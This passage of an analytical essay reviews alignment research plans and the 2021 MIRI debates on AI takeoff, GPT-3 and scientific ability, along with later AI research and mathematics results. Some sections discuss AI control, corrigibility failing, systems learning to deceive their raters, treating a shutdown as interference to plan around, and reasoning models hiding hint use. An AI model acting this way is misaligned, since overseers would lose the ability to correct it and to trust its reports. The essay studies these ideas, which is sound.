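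Neither complaint included a count of researchers or money. Cotra's impression in 2021 was that theory, experiments in toy worlds, and work on making models reliable or interpretable had each received significantly more researchers and money than the kind of project she had in mind. That suggests the first complaint was closer to the truth, at least until then. The second also applies less widely than it seems to. Christiano's team first used human preferences to train game-playing networks that were not transformers, and the problem ARC worked on would arise with any design. A change of design would do the most harm to research on attention heads and other parts that only transformers have.

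### Whether this work speeds up AI

Ziegler and colleagues gave both safety and capability as reasons for their work. Training on people's choices corrects mistakes that imitation leaves in place, so it makes a product more useful as well as better behaved. This gave safety researchers who wanted more time before general AI reason to be uneasy.

Cotra answered that companies and universities were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, roughly 100 times the spending on the kind of safety work she proposed, and that she expected AI spending to grow faster. If a dollar of that safety work advanced AI as much as any other dollar, the work would add about 1% to total progress. A commenter replied that a dollar of safety work might advance general AI more, because safety researchers aim at general AI and most commercial work does not. If their work were ten times as relevant, it would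 add 10%.

MIRI worried that its dataset of written thoughts could make language models more capable. Soares thought that training on it might help them write more coherent plots and keep track of facts more reliably, and that the benefit might extend beyond stories. MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, so it worked on the dataset in secret in mid-2021. It later made the project public because the work was going too slowly, others were already publishing similar ideas, and the likely gain in capability seemed modest.

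The worry has proved largely justified. OpenAI made GPT-3 follow instructions with the method that Ziegler and colleagues had tried on GPT-2, and then used it to build ChatGPT, whose success set off a race among the largest companies. It is less clear how much of this the safety team is responsible for. Another group, Böhm and colleagues, was also training a summariser on human ratings with reinforcement learning in 2019, so the idea would probably have reached a product anyway, perhaps a year or two later. That delay may matter a lot to people who think there is little time to solve alignment.

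### The plans in 2026

Training on people's choices spread further than the other plans. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate GPT-3's answers and write better ones, and it described its goal in Anthropic's words, "helpful, honest and harmless". Developers still use the method, usually alongside other kinds of reinforcement learning. Anthropic adapted it by writing a constitution and having a model do much of the judging that labellers did for GPT-2. The method still has the weakness that Ziegler and colleagues found, because both labellers and models can reward answers that only look right.

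Researchers have continued to run experiments like Cotra's under the name of scalable oversight. In 2022, a team at Anthropic found that people answering hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people without help. Hubinger's list has become a reference work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists both his overview and the original debate proposal in its bibliography, along with newer work on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI safely even if it is trying to subvert the people in charge. These citations are weak evidence that developers follow any of the eleven plans as he described them. ARC still hadn't solved its problem when it turned to a more mathematical one, how to explain formally why a network behaves as it does.

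MIRI closed its dataset project in May 2024. A few months later OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, though OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users. Developers built such models mainly through reinforcement learning rather than by hiring authors, but Soares had been right that visible thoughts would make models more capable. It is less certain that they also make models easier to understand. Experiments at Anthropic in 2025 found that such models often used a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning. MIRI's two checks, prediction and editing, are still reasonable ways to find out when the written reasoning matters.

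By 2024 MIRI had shifted its main focus from technical research to communication and policy. This included trying to persuade the world not to build advanced AI, an option Hubinger had left out of his 2020 list.

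## Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether GPT-3's skills could grow into science

In the autumn of 2021, shortly before MIRI offered its prizes for written thoughts, it set up channels on the chat service Discord where its researchers argued about general AI with people from other groups. Yudkowsky did most of the talking for MIRI, and Soares moderated. Yudkowsky's first opponent was Richard Ngo, who worked on OpenAI's Futures team, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Christiano, Cotra and several others joined later, including Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field.

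MIRI published the logs, which run from early September to late November, as the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations". It deliberately left them raw to give a relatively unfiltered picture of the arguments, and Bensinger posted them in order, lightly edited, in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The logs are hard to read. In Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader calls a September log frustrating because the speakers spend so long on how to argue and so little on the disagreement itself. But a polished essay would probably have left out the tests that Ngo and Yudkowsky proposed and then abandoned, and people can now try some of those tests.

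### How much GPT-3 counted

On 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3's skills might grow into the ability to do science. Ngo began by asking how far GPT-3 supported Christiano's view that researchers more or less had the technology for general AI already and needed to scale it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence. He gave the credit mainly to Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like GPT-3.

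Yudkowsky did not accept that a far larger GPT would match people. The model he had in mind would have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, and would take about 10²⁹ operations to train, about 300,000 times as many. Forecasters chose such figures because they resemble estimates for the human brain, as in Cotra's report. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who knew how general intelligence works would stop trusting the comparison, just as people who know in detail how brains and computers use energy would not estimate a computer's power consumption from a brain's.

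The more Ngo learned about how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, the less he expected AI to make a similar leap, because a sharp change in human culture was part of the cause.

Yudkowsky had ideas about how to build general AI but would not describe them, because publishing them would be dangerous if they were right, and they would make a bad argument if they were wrong. This is consistent, but it left Ngo arguing against a theory he couldn't examine. Ngo couldn't judge it by its record either. He asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before general AI arrived, and Yudkowsky couldn't think of any examples. Yudkowsky thought his theory should rarely allow such predictions. That may be so, but by the standard he had just applied to Amodei, the theory then deserves little credit.

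### The gap between the village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky had long held that the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny next to the difference between a chimpanzee and either of them. Ngo turned this against him:

1. Before anyone builds general AI, narrower systems will do scientific research better than a village idiot.
2. The village idiot still has general intelligence, which a chimpanzee lacks.
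3. People's brains are much alike, so the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is narrow. It would be surprising if the narrower systems ran out of ability exactly there.
4. They will therefore probably outdo Einstein at research too, without being generally intelligent.

Suppose that such a system's ability is equally likely to stop improving at any point on a scale from 0 to 100, and that all people fall between 90 and 95. The chance that it stops within the human range is then one in twenty.

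Yudkowsky rejected the first step. He expected systems without much general intelligence to reach their limit somewhere below the level of the village idiot. But he conceded that the human range was a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional level to beating the world's best players.

Because "village idiot" suggests a damaged mind, Ngo switched the comparison to a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky considered this person far more capable than GPT-3. Ngo agreed about common sense but was much less sure about abstract scientific reasoning, where GPT-3 at least recognised the terms. When Ngo asked for something the person could do and GPT-3 couldn't, Yudkowsky suggested inventing the handaxe. Ngo doubted that people at the 10th percentile invent handaxes, and Yudkowsky answered that in that case GPT-3 certainly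 wouldn't.

Whether the gap is narrow depends on the measure. People's brains differ little, but the research they produce differs enormously, and most people produce none. Yudkowsky argued that science lies at the edge of human ability. He reasoned that if it needed less intelligence, less intelligent people would have developed it earlier. He would not be surprised if a civilisation in which everyone's IQ was 30 points lower never developed general AI.

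Ngo found it suspicious that humanity should happen to be so close to the limit. He pointed out that tinkering can produce a better spear or plough but never relativity, so much of civilisation must have needed less intelligence than modern science does. Yudkowsky's argument explains why it took exceptional people to start science. It is less useful for judging whether less exceptional people, or machines, can continue science once the methods exist, and he admitted that this wasn't obvious.

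### Shallow and deep thinking

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 did a "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking" in very large quantities. It could rearrange sentences about economics better than most people, and he considered this about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic. He described deep thinking with a list:

- throwing away generalisations that guided one's earlier answers, and even one's earlier questions;
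- inventing new ways to represent a question;
- working out which questions to ask, and planning how to answer them;
- doing all this in unfamiliar fields, where a machine can't practise on a billion examples because they would cost too much to produce.

Yudkowsky's standard example of work that needs depth was inventing nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machinery. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does a small part of that job, but Yudkowsky thought it lacked the necessary concepts and could not invent them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to get more and more out of narrow systems, for instance by training one system to produce the training data that another lacked. Yudkowsky replied that the data-producing system would need training data too.

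They also viewed discovery differently. Ngo wondered whether it might depend on flashes of insight from something like pattern-matching, with little connection to the insight's purpose. He compared this to a coach who chooses the exercises while the player's body does nearly all the learning. Yudkowsky thought discovery was goal-directed throughout, because flashes of insight come to people who have learned where to look.

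This mattered for safety because Ngo hoped that people could use narrow systems to do alignment research before anyone built a dangerous one. Yudkowsky asked why a system that could invent nanotechnology would fail to notice that the world contains people and the system itself. If deep thinking brings that kind of awareness, systems would become dangerous at the same time as they became able to help with the research.

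The distinction between deep and shallow thinking has a weakness that Yudkowsky partly acknowledged. Many people had thought that Go would require deeper thought than chess, and that driving would suit machine learning. Then a program beat the best Go players, while the last 0.1% of driving conditions remained unsolved. AI surprises people by succeeding early on tasks that turn out to need only shallow thinking. Yudkowsky therefore took GPT-3 partly as a sign that AI was moving faster than he expected and partly as a sign that its task was shallower than he expected. If he can always choose the second explanation, his view will be hard to disprove.

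### The tests they could not agree on

Ngo kept looking for an experiment on which the two of them would predict different results.

| Proposed test | Why they dropped it |
|---|---|
| A person studies an economics textbook for a month, then competes with GPT-3 on questions such as what inflation is | Yudkowsky: GPT-3 didn't learn from a textbook, so the person's training doesn't match |
| A later GPT holds its own in a debate with an economics professor | Yudkowsky: someone with a good memory and a talent for paraphrase could do it without being able to do science |
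| A later GPT makes good points that no professor has ever made | Ngo: this is very hard to verify, and most professors may not have done it either |
| AI systems write scientific papers that reviewers like | Yudkowsky: students at MIT had already fooled journals with computer-generated nonsense |
| AI systems do advanced mathematics | Both expected mathematics to need less depth than science |

Ngo asked what percentage of people could beat GPT-3's answers after studying the textbook for a month, and Yudkowsky typed a shrug. When Ngo pressed him to choose between 0.5%, 5% and 50%, Yudkowsky answered that nobody could pass as a calculator by reading an arithmetic textbook either. Ngo wanted better answers, not an imitation of GPT-3, but Yudkowsky still thought a textbook was the wrong training. He proposed that the person instead read 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation, write some, and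 be told whether they sounded real. A textbook of 200,000 words comes to about 300,000 tokens, or a millionth of GPT-3's training text. A person who beat GPT-3 after reading it would have learned far more from each page than GPT-3 did, which seems close to what Yudkowsky meant by depth.

Yudkowsky then tried to imagine a headline that would prove him wrong. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable, correct science papers, and he mostly ruled it out for GPT-5, if it had the same design with more layers and more training. Then he considered what people might do in five years if they could use shallow systems in any way they liked. Perhaps a system could be a skilled scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He couldn't rule this out, but he thought it more likely that a system doing science had picked up deep thinking along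 the way.

In November Ngo estimated that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of the change came from arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate, so the discussion of shallow and deep thinking did little to persuade him.

### Why ability might generalise further than alignment

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, from the same month, discusses whether a system that did learn to think deeply would behave well. The two imagined a scaled-up version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that learns from video games, text, puzzles and robots. People then train it to answer messages on the internet by rating its replies, while it is still too weak to do much harm or fool the raters. Later it becomes able to design nanotechnology, and nobody can check its work.

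Yudkowsky expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". By corrigibility he meant whatever would stop a system from turning on its builders after they had made a mistake in building it. He and Soares had several reasons:

- *Practice.* Nearly every training task rewards planning around obstacles, so the system learns this thoroughly and can use it anywhere. Human values are not part of the tasks in the same way.
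- *Substitute goals.* Training may produce a mesa-optimizer with goals of its own. Yudkowsky's example was evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and got builders of Moon rockets.
- *Interference.* Soares compared a plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target through fog and past mirrors. It must correct for whatever scatters or redirects it, and a person who shuts the system down is one more source of scatter.
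- *Faulty ratings.* Wentworth had a similar worry. A system that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that deceiving the raters works.

Shah said he wasn't confident that the scenario was safe or that it was unsafe. He pointed out that a self-driving program trained only in blue cars doesn't fail in red ones, so an unfamiliar situation doesn't by itself make a system go wrong. Much like Wentworth in "Alignment By Default", he thought that training might connect an advanced AI to human concepts it had already learned. He didn't expect this of GPT-3 because he thought it lacked those concepts.

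He also asked whether a much cleverer version of himself or Soares could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while still accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares said he could but would not be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger comes from the planner's motives, not from planning itself. Soares agreed that anyone with a powerful planner that made only such plans would have solved most of the problem, but he thought giving the planner that aim was the hard part.

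Shah complained that when he asked why the aim would be wrong, he often got a circular answer describing what a capable system would do if its aim were wrong. Yudkowsky's later points about evolution and faulty ratings do answer the question. They make a bad aim quite likely, but they don't establish the near-certainty that Shah was objecting to, because evolution is a single case and the argument about ratings assumes that the system learns what the raters do instead of what they mean.

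Yudkowsky also told Shah he expected that people would fiddle with versions of GPT-4 and never get them to reason in writing well enough to design interesting new things. He thought a model would have to do something like science internally to predict what scientists write, but he doubted that training on text alone would produce that ability, which humans had developed through handaxes and spatial reasoning. Shah thought that training would eventually produce it, and that engineers would work out how to let models think longer about harder problems. Yudkowsky allowed that relatively small changes in design might be enough, but he expected the resulting system to be dangerous.

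### AI-written papers and their reviewers

Some AI-written papers got past reviewers in 2025. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Sakana AI sent three manuscripts to a workshop at a machine learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system was accepted to the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

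These acceptances are not evidence for either man's position, because Ngo had recognised that Yudkowsky's view allowed for them. Yudkowsky's low opinion of peer review also has some support. The machine learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, three weak papers have a 49% chance of at least one acceptance.

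Kirgis and colleagues therefore designed a harder test. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so that no model could have read the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model and more money for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results from 1 to 6, and both grades meant rejection. The agent that studied how to control the personas language models adopt scored 2, and the agent that tried to build a detector for data unlike a model's training data scored 1.

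The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all the collaborators the researchers had surveyed expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first ideas resembled the human researchers', but they dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts and raised many of the objections that human graders later made, and it responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. Neither agent ever started over, and both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

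This closely resembles Yudkowsky's list. The agents could produce a reasonable first idea, but they could not abandon its assumptions or reframe the question. They would have looked much more like scientists if they had only had to produce hypotheses.

But the agents were also far better at research than a person at the 10th percentile and well short of professional researchers, which is the gap where Ngo thought it would be odd for AI to stop. That counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that systems without deep intelligence would stall below the level of the village idiot. He had also thought it would be weird to spend a long time with AIs that talk like people and can run their own companies but are not much good at science. AIs had been able to talk like people for nearly four years when Kirgis and colleagues published, though running companies is harder.

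If the agents stay in the gap, Ngo's argument was wrong as well, but if they are passing through it as they improve, his argument may still hold. One round of tests can't show which is happening, and Kirgis and colleagues plan more with newer models. They studied only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

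The experiment is also slightly relevant to Shah's question. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to get a better grade, and the agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them. But Yudkowsky would expect good behaviour from systems this weak, so the result isn't evidence against his forecast about stronger ones.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

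AI did much better at mathematics than at open-ended research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May 2026 an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the proof in a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. On 6 October, just over five years after Yudkowsky wondered what people would manage in five years, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts.

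International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, which has not endorsed the findings.

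OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that ruined the argument in one paper and affected two others, and reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. OpenAI also published proofs of about 42% of the main results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement matches the paper's claim and whether it matters.

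Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. If Sutherland is right, machines have produced a large amount of new mathematics, and Yudkowsky's forecast to Shah looks poor. Models now reason in writing and arrive at interesting new things. But developers trained them with a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, while Yudkowsky's forecast was about models trained on text and human ratings.

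The manuscripts do less to settle the argument with Ngo, who had predicted that mathematics was like Go and that AI could therefore do it shallowly. Yudkowsky had the same sense, though he noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Because a computer can check a proof, a model can practise on as many problems as its developers like, and by Yudkowsky's own definition shallow thinking should do best under those conditions.

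OpenAI hasn't published some details that would help show how deep the work was. Sutherland wants to see the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which might show what kinds are beyond it. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had thought of some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or ran against expert opinion. Yudkowsky's list includes working out which questions to ask. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

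The writing can also make it hard to tell whether a proof contains a new concept, which Byrnes doubts language models can produce. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper.

### Whose idea it was

Yudkowsky asked Ngo whether a future GPT's good points would be new or come from something it had read. People have since asked this about two of the most prominent claims of AI discoveries. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

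The other claim is closer to the kind of science Yudkowsky had in mind, because it concerns the physical world. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026) that Anthropic credited its model with a part in discovering the system. According to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

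If Claude mainly put together what the group had told it, the case fits Yudkowsky's description of shallow work, though that work could still be useful to the scientists. If Claude contributed the idea that made sense of the findings, the case supports Ngo's expectation that narrow systems would do more and more of science. To tell which happened, someone would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude added.

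## Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky on whether progress would be gradual

Yudkowsky began a longer argument with Christiano on 14 September 2021, three weeks before he and Ngo discussed GPT-3 and science. It was about takeoff, the passage from weak AI to AI that can reshape the world, and continued on and off until late November. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff and Yudkowsky a sudden one.

The log MIRI (2021) posted on 22 November begins with Yudkowsky reading Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and typing objections as he goes. Cotra joined a week later. In the log MIRI (2021) posted on 25 November, she often tries to turn the disagreement into something the two men could bet on.

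### Two pictures of takeoff

Christiano's essay gives a test for a gradual takeoff. World output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In 2021 output was growing by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in about 20 years. A four-year doubling needs 19% a year, so even the gradual version would be faster than any growth on record. His reasoning was roughly this:

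1. Developers improve their systems step by step, so a slightly worse AI comes before an incredibly powerful one.
2. The slightly worse AI is already worth a fortune. If it pays to raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have paid somebody to raise half as much six months earlier.
3. These profits attract so much money and talent that nobody can get far ahead of the field with one clever idea.
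4. AI gradually takes over AI research. If AI output doubles every year while people do the research, the next doublings might take six months, then three.

If the first interval is six months and each later one is half as long as the one before, they add up to a year. Christiano's scenario therefore also ends in very rapid change, but only after several years of obvious upheaval.

Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow on trend until an AI killed everyone. He thought weaker AI would barely affect world output because regulators and institutions would not let it. Designing a vaccine already took about a day, for example, and most of the remaining delay was getting permission to sell it. He also thought Christiano's third step assumed a world with no secrets, in which everybody knows which research will be valuable. His counterexamples were the Wright brothers and the builders of the first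 nuclear reactor, who had worked apart from much larger industries. Christiano answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and that by then many people were working on aeroplanes.

Yudkowsky's best argument that small improvements can have sudden effects was an analogy to nuclear reactors. If each neutron in a pile of uranium sets off an average of *k* new ones, then after 10,000 rounds a pile with *k* = 0.999 has almost no neutrons left, while a nearly identical pile with *k* = 1.001 has about 22,000 for every one it began with. An AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold, after which it would need no help from people. Yudkowsky and Christiano both called this "foom".

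Christiano accepted that such a line might exist, but he expected the first AI across it to be slow. He proposed asking how long any given AI would take to foom if it worked alone, and he guessed that this time was halving about once a year. At that rate, an AI that needs a month would come about five years before one that needs a day.

The reactor also fits Christiano's view. When *k* is 1.0001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 6,900 generations, and when *k* is 1.01, it doubles about every 70. The outcome depends on how long the builders take to raise *k* from 1.0001 to 1.01. Cotra described the disagreement in much the same way. Both men thought that GPT-3 would never foom, however long it ran. Yudkowsky expected the time an AI system would need to foom to drop from infinity to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then shrink.

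Christiano saw no "core of generality" missing from GPT-3 and expected larger models to gradually reach human level. But he also called GPT-3 "really dumb", expected constant improvements to the design, and thought the training objective might have to change. According to MIRI's summary of the logs, he believed that GPT-3 was essentially the technology for AGI and that people only needed to scale it up steadily over the coming decades, which is close to what he wrote but too simple. His case for a gradual takeoff didn't depend on GPT-3, since he had made it a year before GPT-2 came out.

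### Whether GPT-3 was a jump

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, like AlphaGo, had surprised people who expected smooth progress. He asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any measure would capture the change in kind that many people had felt. Christiano wanted to discuss a particular use of the models instead. He also pointed out that a 100-fold increase in spending is large.

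The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | From GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Jump or trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against model size | Fell about as the formula predicted | Trend |
| Loss against the calendar | The same fall, in 15 months | Fast, because OpenAI spent so much more |
| Benchmark scores | Most rose steadily with size, but two-digit addition leapt between the two largest GPT-3 models | Some of each |
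| Income | Neither model earned much | No jump |
| Users' impressions | Many people felt a change in kind | Jump |

Christiano relied on the first two rows and Yudkowsky on the last. Both thought GPT-3 had few uses, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky compared it to a self-driving car that handles only 99% of situations and is therefore almost worthless. Christiano thought GPT-3 was mostly just stupid.

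A model's abilities can change suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly. One reason, as janus had argued, is that small gains on each token can add up to success on a long task. Another is that a skill that affects few tokens barely changes the average loss. A third is that people usually see only the model's top-ranked answer. If a model assigns 45% probability to the right answer on a certain kind of sum and 55% to one wrong answer, and always outputs the likelier one, it gets every such sum wrong. A slightly larger model with those probabilities reversed gets every one right, though its loss on that token is only 0.2 nats lower.

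Christiano had already expected scores on hard problems to stay flat for a while and then rise, so he wanted tests that cover a range of difficulty. Models would get half of the easy sums right early and half of the hard ones right later, so the average score would rise smoothly. A jump on one narrow test is therefore weak evidence for a sudden takeoff. But a smooth average doesn't rule one out, because models might gain all the abilities needed for AI research at about the same time.

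Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what GPT-3 lacked. Yudkowsky thought a later GPT would need at least one large design change to understand what it was doing. Christiano named some possible changes, and Yudkowsky rated their size. By Yudkowsky's ratings, large changes were already happening more than once a year, mostly with small effects, so counting them could not settle the disagreement. He thought one of Christiano's examples, internal random choices trained by reinforcement learning, sounded large. The reasoning models developers have built since 2024 resemble this example, because they randomly sample each token of their reasoning and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that works. But they are still transformers with a changed training objective, which is roughly what Christiano expected.

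### Go programs and apes

Each man thought history supported his view, and they spent hours on two examples, the first of which was Go. Christiano calculated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year (a stone is a unit of playing strength) from 1980 to 2015. AlphaGo's first version was four or five stones better than the programs of four years earlier, so it was about on trend. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's later versions were five years ahead of the trend, then raised this to about ten as he worked through the figures. He attributed their lead to how few people had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it, and he did not expect AI in general to be so neglected.

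That explanation is reasonable, but Yudkowsky could point out that nobody had used it beforehand to predict that AI would beat a Go champion in 2016. He admitted that he hadn't predicted it either. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed.

The second example was human evolution. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of people's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every version of their systems useful. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because evolution had still shown that a small addition to a brain can bring a huge range of new skills.

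Christiano suspected that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mostly in size. He extrapolated from how intelligence varies with brain size among people and estimated that a chimpanzee would be about four standard deviations below the average person, equivalent to an IQ of 40. That made the gap look like a larger version of the differences among people. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison was fair, since many people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, not just smaller ones. He also asked why there were no brilliant elephants if size was enough, since their brains are three or four times as heavy as a person's. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer connections between neurons. Yudkowsky thought elephants could easily have evolved more connections if that was all they needed.

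In November, Yudkowsky compared AI developers to an investor who wants faster animals. For millions of years, the investor would have funded cheetahs and ignored early humans, who became the fastest animals only once they could build vehicles, when the contest was nearly over. General AI might likewise look like a poor investment until just before it took over. Christiano agreed that this is how it went for humans, but he thought the important question was when AI would start to help design the next AI, which has no parallel in the cheetah story. He expected mediocre general AI to be enormously valuable for that work years before general AI became dangerous.

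### The biological estimate

If brains differ mainly in size, the computation a brain performs is a sensible guide to how much a machine will need. Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI relied on such comparisons between brains and machines. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky argues in his fictional dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* that these methods aren't informative.

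Yudkowsky's main example in the logs was Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a humanlike mind would need 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had predicted the growth of computing power very well and everything else badly, because the arrival of general AI also depends on algorithms, and counting the brain's operations doesn't help predict whether anyone will find better ones. If somebody finds a method that needs a thousandth of the computation, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, general AI becomes affordable 25 years earlier.

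Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer, replied in December 2021. He argued that Moravec's predictions look good in hindsight, that Cotra's report was meant to give a soft upper bound rather than a single best date, and that it did not assume general AI would come from deep learning. The second point is his strongest, since a discovery can only bring the date forward from what known methods would achieve. But the report gave even odds by a particular decade, so it was natural to read it as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could both be right about Moravec, whose forecast looks prescient if read as 2030 but about 20 years too early if read as the date of the supercomputer. Christiano and Cotra thought he had meant 2030. Yudkowsky complained that people choose the right trend line only after they know what happened.

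### The search for a bet

Christiano found this kind of argument exasperating. Yudkowsky kept telling him that people who shared Christiano's views would be surprised, but made no predictions about what would happen before the end of the world. Christiano said he would bet on anything Yudkowsky liked, including benchmark scores, the income from coding models, wages, and the size of industries.

Yudkowsky had trouble accepting Christiano's offer to bet, because for the next few years he too would mostly extend the trend lines. He expected some trend to break upward but could not say which, so he wanted to bet on a whole collection of them, much as an investor insures against a market crash without knowing when it will come. Christiano was willing, but they never agreed on a collection. They also considered a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before the end of the world.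 Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky could have won only if everyone died before such a year occurred.

On 3 November Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a new program that had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, the still images that make up a game. MuZero, the DeepMind program it built on, had trained on 200 million. He wrote that this, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero.

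The comparison suggested an improvement of up to 2,000 times, but it was misleading because MuZero had also reached a higher level of play. Gwern estimated that MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano roughly estimated that progress over the previous years had been fourfold, then twofold, and now fourfold again. The previous record for learning from so few frames belonged to a small academic group, not to MuZero. EfficientZero essentially combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of planning. DeepMind then published a similar result, so it had not fallen behind outside researchers.

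Yudkowsky conceded that fourfold progress in two years was ordinary and told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". He added that someone who expects occasional jumps should expect to lose such points in most weeks. For example, if Christiano gives a 0.2% chance of a jump in any week and Yudkowsky gives 1%, each quiet week shifts the odds towards Christiano by less than 1%, and 99 quiet weeks multiply them by 2.2. A single jump shifts the odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of five. The reasoning is sound, and no single quiet result could refute Yudkowsky's view, but he could still lose the argument if a few years passed without jumps.

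### The olympiad bet

The bet they settled on concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best high-school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. The bet grew out of two suggestions from September. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely able to do something to better than anyone, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. Christiano had offered to estimate how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an olympiad medallist.

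In February 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky published their odds that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Christiano had first said less than 4%. After looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, he gave an 8% chance of gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, according to the Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He kept 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky said more than 16%. The terms were a little loose. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano clarified on Manifold that he wanted the bet to cover only an AI built before the contest it was tested on.

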